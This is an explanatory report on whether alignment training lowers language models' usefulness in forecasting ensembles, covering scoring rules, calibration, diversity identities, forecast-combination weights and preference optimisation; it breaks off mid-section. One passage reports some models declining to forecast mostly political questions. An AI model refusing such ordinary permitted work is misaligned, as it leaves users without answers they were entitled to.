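# Does alignment reduce the value of language models in forecasting ensembles?

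## Forecasting ensembles and what alignment changes in a model

A forecasting ensemble combines several forecasts of the same event into one probability. Its members may be people, statistical models, prediction markets or large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An ensemble usually scores better than its typical member because the members' mistakes partly cancel, and they cancel more when the members make different mistakes.

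Nearly every language model in public use has been through alignment, the part of its training that makes it helpful, honest and safe. Alignment changes how a model answers, and it may lead models from different companies to give similar answers. It is unsettled whether alignment makes models more or less useful in an ensemble. A direct test would compare ensembles of the same models before and after alignment, on the same future events. No published study appears to have done this, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence about each step in the argument.

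### One question, several forecasts

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, in a test set dated 1 July 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. Suppose three models give probabilities of 30%, 40% and 65%. The ensemble's forecast could be either the mean, 45%, or the median, 40%. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, takes the median on yes-or-no questions, so one extreme answer has little effect on the forecast.

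The simplest ensemble consists of several runs of one model. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question produces somewhat different reasoning and a somewhat different number each time. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, combines multiple runs this way, according to its developer. Averaging reduces the random part of the error but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

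Other developers combine different models. The highest-ranked open-source entry in that tournament took the median of several leading models' forecasts. Its developer, Jan Flatley-Feldman, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others.

A model's forecasts can also be combined with those of a human crowd or a market. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) blended the forecasts of four models with prices from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone. Forecasts can also mix without anyone averaging them, because a model that sees the market's prices may move towards them. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the prices in a trading exercise, its disagreement with the market fell by about half. Any test that shows a model the current price therefore partly measures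 the accuracy of that price.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If UK growth beat the threshold, the ensemble's 45% forecast scores (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025. This is better than its three members' average score of 0.324, but worse than the 0.1225 for the model that forecast 65%.

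A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), as Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced a continuously updated benchmark of the same name. That score is easy to beat when most questions resolve the same way. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested models without search tools on about 1,500 Polymarket questions about events after the models' training data ended. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved Yes scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which looks like a respectable improvement on 0.25 but a rather small one on 0.216. Wang and colleagues convert the Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

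The log score is the other common rule for event probabilities, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In the form where lower is better, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an event does not occur, forecasts of 55% and 95% get Brier scores of 0.30 and 0.90, and log scores of 0.80 and 3.00. The Brier score can never exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so a few confident misses can ruin a forecaster's average score. Both rules are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

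Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Wang and colleagues sort forecasts into ten equal-width bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

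ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each of fifty events, of which 70% happen, and 20% to each of fifty others, of which 20% happen. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

Good calibration does not make a forecaster informative. Someone who gives the overall base rate for every question can have perfect calibration and know nothing about any of them. A standard breakdown of the Brier score, the Murphy decomposition, separates the two properties:

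Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split, so it is the same for every forecaster on a given set of questions. Tao and colleagues found that the average of their four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. Conversely, in the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 came within one Brier Index point of GPT-6 Astra even though its calibration error was nearly twice as large (0.110 against 0.058). Poor calibration is the less serious fault for someone building an ensemble, because a simple correction can often reduce it, while no correction can add information that the forecasts lack.

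### From base model to aligned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to give a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. They minimise the log score, applied to tokens instead of events. Because this score is proper, pretraining moves the model's token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the question about UK growth, it might write a news report or add five more questions to the list.

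Post-training is all training after pretraining. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, but the text is far less varied, often written in one tone and to one standard for a good reply.

Preference optimisation follows. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, and then train the language model to maximise

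expected reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. With a small β, the model can concentrate its probability on a few highly rated answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method compares stated probabilities with actual outcomes. Raters may like an answer that sounds cautious or one that sounds sure, and their approval does not depend on how often such events happen.

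Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or the output of a piece of code. Forecast training is a variant of this in which the model states a probability and, once the event resolves, receives a reward based on its score. The score again comes from a proper scoring rule, now applied to events.

Alignment here means preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It excludes reinforcement learning on checkable results, which is also a form of post-training. These stages are hard to separate in practice because companies interleave them and disclose few details. Comparing a base model with the finished chat model measures the combined effect of every stage in between, so it supports a claim about alignment only if the researchers held the other stages fixed.

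Several forecasting papers use "base model" to mean a chat model that has not yet had extra training in forecasting. In this report, the term means a model that has only been pretrained. A model's name sometimes shows whether it is aligned. For example, the "Instruct" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues tested, indicates an aligned model.

### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Metaculus gives its own bots a news summary, tells them to consider how each outcome could come about, and requires a last line of the form "Probability: ZZ%". It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly. The resulting probability depends on these instructions as well as on the model.

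Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes for its next token instead of a written answer. If the prompt ends just before a Yes or No, and the model gives 0.36 to Yes and 0.24 to No, with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.24) = 60%. This method suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to state a percentage. It works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning has often already settled on a conclusion that the final token merely repeats. Many commercial services do not show token probabilities.

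Researchers can also ask a model for a plain Yes or No many times and use the share of Yes answers as its forecast. Sixty Yes answers out of a hundred give 60%, with a standard error of about five percentage points from the sampling alone. This produces one forecast from one model, whereas averaging ten stated probabilities makes an ensemble of ten.

The methods can produce very different forecasts from the same model. A chat model that states a probability of 60% may still answer Yes in 98 runs out of 100, because Yes is the better single answer each time. Counting those answers would give a forecast of 98%. This complicates comparisons between base and aligned models, since researchers often read a base model's forecast from its token probabilities and an aligned model's from its written answer. A difference between the two may come from the training or from the method. Using one method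 for both models removes that ambiguity, although a method that suits one may work poorly for the other.

### Where the questions come from, and how well AI does

Much of the evidence comes from two continuing contests. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its dataset questions come from templates filled with economic, conflict and other data, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the original design that Karger and colleagues describe, ForecastBench releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks, half of them made by pairing other questions. Until a market question resolves, each forecast gets a provisional score based on its squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the preceding day, so staying close to the crowd improves the score during that period.

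The Metaculus AI Benchmark, now named FutureEval, is a series of seasonal tournaments. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus also runs dozens of its own bots with a common prompt, which makes the underlying models easier to compare.

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin it could not distinguish from zero. In the second quarter of 2025 the margin had been 20.03. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting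 records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. Results against markets are mixed. Tao and colleagues' four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market (lower is better). Wang and colleagues found six of eight agents roughly level with Polymarket, though on only 54 questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trailed the market in the first study and ranked second overall in the second, so the choice of models probably does not explain the whole difference. The studies also differed in how models got information. Wang and colleagues let each agent do its own research, with up to 100 tool calls per question, while Tao and colleagues gave every model the same stored search results. None of these comparisons includes a base model, so they do not measure how alignment affects forecasting.

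### How alignment could change a member's worth

Alignment could affect a model's value to an ensemble through its accuracy, its calibration or its dependence on the other members. Accuracy may well improve, since an aligned model follows resolution rules and uses search tools more readily than a base model does. But an aligned model may also refuse to answer some questions, and it then contributes nothing to the ensemble's forecasts on them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of Wang and colleagues' questions, mostly political ones. Safety training is the likely source of these refusals, though Wang and colleagues did not trace them to a stage of training.

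Calibration can suffer from hedging, which keeps probabilities too close to 50%, or from overconfidence, which pushes them too far away. Tao and colleagues found that events that Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. If an error like that is stable, whoever runs the ensemble can learn it from past questions and adjust the model's forecasts before combining them. The error then reduces the ensemble's accuracy less than one would expect from the model's own score.

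Dependence between models is harder to see, because it does not show up in any one model's score. One of Tao and colleagues' questions asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models, each from a different developer, had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only a count of exactly 226 would make the answer Yes. Three of them still gave Yes a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%. The answer was No. Any average of those three forecasts scores at least 0.18 on the question, against 0.004 for the market.

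## When a forecaster is worth adding to an ensemble

The Panama Canal question shows that averaging cannot help when the members of an ensemble miss in the same direction. When they miss in different directions, the ensemble's gain can be calculated in the same way for people, epidemic models and language models. The calculation shows which changes in a model's forecasts would matter to an ensemble, but not what alignment does to a model.

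### Member error minus disagreement

Take N forecasts of one event, p₁ to p_N, with mean m, and let y be the outcome (1 or 0). Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (pᵢ − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y). Over all the members, the last term averages to zero, because the distances above the mean cancel those below it. Rearranging what remains gives

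(m − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus a diversity term, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the ensemble's. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity for ensembles of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). They called the diversity term "ambiguity", so the identity is often called the ambiguity decomposition.

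Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0867. The mean forecast is 0.733, and the diversity term is 0.0156. The ensemble's error is 0.0867 − 0.0156 = 0.0711. If the event had not happened, the members' average error would have been 0.5533 and the ensemble's 0.5378, again a difference of 0.0156. The diversity term doesn't depend on the outcome, so anyone can compute it for questions that are still open.

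The diversity term is never negative, so the mean never scores worse than its members do on average. It may well score worse than its best member, as it does here, where the forecast of 0.9 had a squared error of only 0.01. The guarantee covers only the mean under squared error. On the UK growth question, for example, the median of 40% would score 0.36 if growth beat the threshold, worse than the members' average of 0.324. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work.

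In practice the median often does as well as the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that sends several language-model agents to research each question separately. On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single run picked at random had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better), while the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. By the identity, the gap of 0.0042 between the single run and the mean is an estimate of the diversity term. Its square root is about 0.065, so a typical run was six or seven percentage points from the mean of the ten.

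The log score has a similar identity, but Wood and colleagues prove that it is exact only when the ensemble averages the members' log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], instead of their probabilities. For forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging the log-odds gives a combined forecast of 0.76. Its log score is better than the members' average score by 0.049, whether or not the event happens. The usual method, averaging the probabilities, gives 0.733, which is better than the members' average score by 0.014 if the event happens and by 0.152 if it does not. This forecast still cannot score worse than the members' average, but its gain depends on the outcome as well as on how much the members disagree. Neither identity covers extremizing, which moves a combined probability away from 50%.

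### The effective number of forecasters

The identity describes forecasts that already exist. Predicting what further members would add takes a model of their errors. In the simplest one, N forecasters are right on average, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

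variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

With independent errors (ρ = 0) this is σ² ÷ N. A correlated group of N is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Twelve members count as 3.75 independent ones when their correlation, ρ, is 0.2, and as 1.2 when it is 0.8. Adding more of the same kind soon helps very little, because the effective number of members can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 5 when ρ is 0.2 and 1.25 when ρ is 0.8. In the more correlated group, the first twelve members already provide 98% of that maximum.

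Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper limits on the set's precision. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same formula and limit to panels of language models that judge answers.

The formula leaves out bias, the part of the error that does not average to zero over many questions. An ensemble's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, and adding members reduces only the variance. If every member is ten percentage points too high on a certain kind of question, the average is also ten points too high, which adds 0.01 to the ensemble's Brier score regardless of the number of members.

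### When a weaker member helps

Real forecasters differ in accuracy, and the hard choice is usually whether to add one that is less accurate than those already in the ensemble. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger looked in 1969 for the weights on two forecasts that minimise the variance of the combined error. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger groups of forecasts in 1974.

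Let the first forecaster's errors have standard deviation σ₁ and the second's σ₂, and give the second a weight w. The combined error has variance

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Start with all the weight on the first forecaster and move a tiny share to the second. The variance changes by 2w(ρσ₁σ₂ − σ₁²), plus terms too small to matter, so it falls only if ρσ₂ is less than σ₁. The second member thus deserves a positive weight only if

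ρ < σ₁ ÷ σ₂

A second forecaster whose typical error is 25% larger than the first's is worth including at any correlation below 0.8. Above that, the best non-negative weight is zero. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the same condition for both weights to lie between zero and one. The teaching note *Combination of Forecasts* goes through the calculus for the best weight itself, which for the second member is

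w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Most forecasting ensembles weight every member equally instead, so a new member must meet a stricter condition to improve the ensemble. The table pairs one forecaster, whose error variance is 1, with different second members.

| Second member's σ | Correlation ρ | Variance with equal weights | Best weight for the second member | Variance with the best weight |
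|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.00 |

Adding an equally good but very similar forecaster (σ = 1, ρ = 0.9) reduces the variance by only 5%. Adding one whose typical error is 20% larger, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with the first's, reduces it by 9%. At the same correlation but with σ = 1.4, the new member makes the plain average worse than the first forecaster alone, though it would still help if given a weight of 19%.

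The 19% weight is hard to find because nobody knows the true variances and correlations. People estimate them from past questions, so the estimated weights contain errors. An ensemble of twelve has 66 pairwise correlations to estimate. Claeskens and colleagues show that, when the errors in the weights are independent of the forecasts, they increase the combined forecast's error variance by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the third row of the table, a standard deviation of 0.19 in the estimated weight cancels the whole benefit of the second member. Claeskens and colleagues use these errors to explain the puzzle in their title, that "optimal" weights often do worse than a plain average.

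Equal weights do less harm in a large ensemble because each new member gets only a small share of the weight. As the ensemble grows, the test for adding a new forecaster at equal weight approaches the Bates–Granger condition, with the existing ensemble in place of the first forecaster. But the ensemble is usually more accurate than its typical member, so the new forecaster needs a lower correlation with the ensemble than it would need with a typical member.

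On 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price 0.111. Alur and colleagues fitted the best blend of the two, which gave the AIA Forecaster a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. Those figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.8, below the Bates–Granger limit of √(0.111 ÷ 0.126) = 0.94. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AIA Forecaster was more accurate than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. The fitted blend gave the market a weight of 0.14, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.58, and scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fitting. That is worse than the AIA Forecaster alone, as might be expected when the weight is so uncertain.

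In their 1969 paper, reprinted in Granger's *Essays in Econometrics* (2001), Bates and Granger point to two sources of low correlation between forecasters. One forecaster may use information that the other has not considered, or may make a different assumption about how the variables are related. Bates and Granger warn that combining forecasts based on different assumptions does not necessarily improve on the better of the two forecasts. The shared search results in Tao and colleagues' tests largely removed differences in information, whereas agents that do their own research can differ in both information and assumptions.

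### What one member contributes

The most direct way to measure a member's marginal value is to remove it and score the ensemble again. In the example of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event that happens, removing the 0.9 raises the ensemble's squared error from 0.071 to 0.1225, while removing the 0.6 lowers it to 0.04. The 0.9 therefore helps and the 0.6 hurts, even though both are far from the mean and add to the diversity term. If the event had not happened, the reverse would be true. Because a member's effect on a single question depends on the outcome, its value has to be averaged over many questions.

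*Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) breaks this measure into parts for squared error. A member is worth more when its errors are small and the other members' errors are large. It is also worth more when its errors tend to have the opposite sign to theirs, and when the other members' errors resemble one another. The last condition means that a forecaster can gain value without changing, if the other members' errors become more alike.

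One example comes from four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts, made on 27 November 2021. Three of the models had error scores of 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4 (lower is better). The model with the worst score was the most valuable of the three to the ensemble, because most of the others predicted too few deaths and it alone predicted too many. A model that usually predicts too many deaths will help only while the others predict too few. This example also covers only one date and one state, and the model's value was clear only in hindsight.

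Language models can show the same gap between accuracy and value. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of models on 113 yes-or-no questions from the Metaculus AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. Each team made five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and the researchers scored all 101 possible teams. The best team used the forecast-trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each.

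They then looked for the best ensemble that excluded each model in turn. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding the forecast-trained model lowered it by about 0.6 points, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. GPT-5 and Gemini gave similar forecasts, so each could replace the other, and their small individual effects don't show that an ensemble could do without both. Kim and colleagues' second measure, based on the Shapley value from game theory, handles such cases by averaging a model's contribution over all the smaller ensembles it could join.

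Aitchison and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they chose the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, so the ranking of the members is more believable than the number of points. The experiment supports the link between distinctive forecasts and ensemble value. Because all five models had been post-trained, it does not show whether alignment makes forecasts less distinctive.

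### Why disagreement has no value in itself

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote of the networks in an ensemble, "We want the networks to disagree!", but on the condition that the disagreement does not increase the members' own errors. If the first of the earlier forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 is lowered by 0.1 and the last is raised by 0.1, the mean stays at 0.733. The diversity term rises from 0.0156 to 0.0422, but the members' average error rises by the same amount, from 0.0867 to 0.1133, so the ensemble's error is still 0.0711. Any noise that leaves the mean unchanged has this effect. In a small group, noise usually doesn't cancel completely, and what remains makes the ensemble worse on average.

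Wood and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to maximise diversity. In one experiment, they compared an ensemble of small neural networks with an ensemble of larger ones at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks' predictions differed more from one another, but the larger networks were so much more accurate individually that their ensemble performed better.

Error correlations can mislead for the same reason. Suppose each of twelve forecasters has an error made up of a shared part with variance 0.5 and an independent private part with variance 0.5. The correlation between their errors is 0.5, and their average forecast has an error variance of 0.542. If training halves the variance of the private part, the correlation rises to 0.67, but the error variance of the average falls to 0.521 because each forecaster has become more accurate. A higher correlation harms an ensemble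 when the members' individual accuracy stays the same.

This matters for output collapse, in which a model's answers narrow until repeated samples are nearly the same. For example, a model might forecast 20% in six runs out of ten and 70% in the other four, on a type of question where 40% of the events happen. The mean of many runs is 40%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A single run has an expected score of 0.30, and the 0.06 difference is the diversity term.

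Training could now make the model give 40% every time. The diversity term drops to zero, a single run improves to 0.24, and the average of many runs still scores 0.24. This collapse onto the mean doesn't make the ensemble less accurate, and it saves money because one run now scores as well as the average of many.

Training could instead make the model give its most common answer, 20%, every time. A single run would then score 0.28, better than the 0.30 it scored before, but the average of many runs would also score 0.28, worse than the original 0.24. The training would improve the result on the usual test, where one model answers once, but it would harm the ensemble, because the minority of runs at 70% had kept the average accurate. If only 20% of such events happened, however, the most common answer would be right, and giving it every time would improve both scores.

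Which of these collapses is an improvement depends on how the answers are scored. Wood and colleagues show that the natural way to combine answers follows from the scoring rule. It is the mean for squared error and the majority answer when each answer is simply right or wrong. Settling on its most common answer is therefore sensible for a model taking a quiz but risky for one making a probability forecast. The risk is greatest when researchers use the share of Yes answers as the forecast, because a collapse onto the majority answer pushes that share towards 0% or 100%.

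When different models grow more alike, the effect on an equally weighted ensemble also depends on where their forecasts move. If they all move to their previous average, the ensemble loses nothing. If they all move towards one popular answer, the ensemble's forecast does too, which is harmful whenever that answer is further from the truth than the old average was. Measuring how similar the models are cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires the ensemble's score, or at least the members' scores together with the diversity term.

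### The outcome that all forecasters share

Error correlation has another weakness on yes-or-no questions. The outcome is either 1 or 0, so even a perfect forecast of 50% is off by 0.5, and all forecasts near 50% miss in the same direction. Their errors are therefore similar even if the forecasters' reasoning had nothing in common.

Suppose the true probability is 50%, and two forecasters each state it with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The shared outcome adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each forecaster's error, and the noise adds 0.01. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25 ÷ 0.26 = 0.96, even though their noise is independent. If the true probability were 10%, the correlation would be 0.90. Error correlation therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as the forecasters, so researchers cannot safely compare it across datasets.

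The formula for the effective number implies that twelve such forecasters with a correlation of 0.96 are worth 1.04 independent ones. This is correct for the total Brier score, which improves only from 0.26 to 0.2508 when all twelve are averaged. But nobody can expect to score below 0.25, so averaging removes eleven twelfths of the avoidable error, and a small gain in the Brier score can be a large share of the possible gain.

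The Bates–Granger condition remains a valid test despite this problem if the correlation and the error sizes come from the same raw errors. It requires the covariance of the two forecasters' errors to be smaller than the variance of the first forecaster's errors, and the shared outcome adds the same amount to both. Comparing 0.8 with 0.94 for the AIA Forecaster and the market is therefore valid, but the 0.8 alone would be poor evidence that the system and the traders make the same mistakes.

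One remedy is to compare the forecasts directly, since the outcome cancels when one forecaster's error is subtracted from the other's. Aitchison and colleagues do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. But two excellent forecasters will also be close together, because both are near the truth. Another remedy is to subtract a good estimate of the true probability, such as a market price, from both forecasts and correlate the differences. This works only as well as the estimate does, because any error in it affects both differences and again makes the forecasters look alike.

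Studies of classification can make the same mistake. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of Yes votes per package was about three times what independent votes would produce, which implies a correlation of 0.52. The paper concludes that the five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, but it calculates this from their votes rather than their errors. Some packages are relevant, and good models should agree about them. Five models that classified every package correctly would count as a single evaluation under this method. Any figure for the similarity of language models should be checked for whether it was calculated from their errors or only from their answers.

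### Twenty-eight epidemic models

COVID-19 forecasts in the United States show how far a large ensemble can fall short of the ideal. Research groups sent forecasts to a central hub, which combined them into an ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in public statements. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks from April 2020.

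Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measure each model's average absolute error against a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation. The median model's error was 13% lower than the naive forecast's, the best model's was 33% lower, and the ensemble's was 34% lower. They calculate that an ensemble of 28 unbiased models, each only 5% better than the naive forecast, should have been 97% better if the models' errors had been independent. They attribute the gap mainly to correlation. Among the hub's models for case numbers, the average correlation between errors was about 0.60, and many pairs exceeded 0.95. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average correlation within a cluster was 0.82. Most of the models used similar methods and the same few sources of data.

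The 97% is too high because Dudley and Eisenberg divide the absolute error by 28, the number of models. Averaging divides the variance of the error by the number of models, so it divides the typical error by the square root of that number. Dividing by √28 gives an improvement of about 82%, still far above 34%. The count of 28 also seems high, since it appears to include the ensemble itself and two deliberately naive models.

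With the square root included, the formula for correlated errors predicts the ensemble's accuracy fairly well. At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. If each is 13% better than the naive forecast, as the median model was, the ensemble should be about 32% better, close to the 34% observed. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases between July 2020 and December 2022, while the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths over a different period.

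The shared-outcome problem applies here too. An unexpected new variant makes every model's forecast too low in the same weeks, whatever its method, so part of the 0.60 reflects events that no model could have predicted. A more varied set of models would have narrowed the gap between 34% and 82% but not closed it. Besides leading the best single model by one point, the ensemble spared its users from having to pick that model in April 2020, when nobody knew which would turn out to be the best.

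## The view that alignment lowers a model's value

Some writers on AI suspect that alignment makes language models worse forecasters. Their argument began with calibration, but if the mechanism behind it works as they describe, alignment also makes repeated runs of one model more alike, and perhaps models from different companies too.

### Forecasts that stay near 50%

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* compares the median forecast of nine top bots with that of ten professional forecasters on 113 questions in a tournament from the third quarter of 2024. The professionals won by 11.3 points per question. They were willing to go below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented that this sounded like "'flattened logits' or loss of calibration in tuned models". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities,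 and flattening them brings those probabilities closer together. Gwern assumed that every bot used a tuned model, and named OpenAI's original davinci models and the base version of Meta's Llama 3 405B as alternatives that "ought to have better calibration". Metaculus replied that it had not yet come across anyone who claimed to have used a base model.

Tao Lin drew the same contrast a year earlier in a comment on dynomight's *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), writing that chat models are poorly calibrated when they predict, "whereas base models (in some cases) have perfect calibration". Lin expected base models to fail at forecasting too, but slightly less than chat models, and had more hope for models fine-tuned on a fairly large dataset.

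The two comments respond to opposite faults. dynomight had asked GPT-4, an aligned model, 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold and found it overconfident. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. Gwern was instead describing hedging. In the discussion of dynomight's post, Gwern also looked at GPT-4's forecasts in a different Metaculus tournament, which bunched around 60%, and thought the model had been "tuned to be mealy-mouthed". Alignment could produce both faults, but anyone correcting a model's forecasts has to know which fault it has, because extremizing helps a model that hedges and makes an overconfident one worse.

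The 2024 tournament only partly supports Gwern's reading. The bots knew less than the professionals, so their forecasts should have stayed nearer the middle even if they were perfectly calibrated. The professionals' forecasts were on average 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, while the bots' were only 21 points higher. The bots also leaned towards Yes. Events that they put at 29% happened 12% of the time. Hedging could explain that, but if the bots were hedging, the events they thought likely should also have happened more often than they forecast, and their five worst results were forecasts of 70–75% on questions that resolved No.

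Aligned models have since nearly caught up with the professional forecasters, so even if alignment makes a model's forecasts worse, it does not keep the model far below their level. The base versions of these models might still have been more valuable to an ensemble.

### How preference training concentrates probability

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text. Suppose that after a certain kind of evidence, 30% of the documents in that text give the answer "20%", 40% give "40%", and 30% give "60%". The model gets its best log score by assigning these answers probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. If it put all its probability on "40%", the penalty would be infinite, because the other 60% of documents give answers to which it assigned zero probability.

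Preference optimisation scores one answer at a time. If the model maximised expected reward and nothing else, it would do best by always giving the answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and argue that plain reward maximisation cannot avoid it. The penalty on distance from the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, holds the collapse back. With the penalty included, the best possible distribution has an exact form:

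π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, call it π* and solve the formula for r(y). Substituting the result into the training objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × (KL distance of the model from π*)

The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the distance is zero. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

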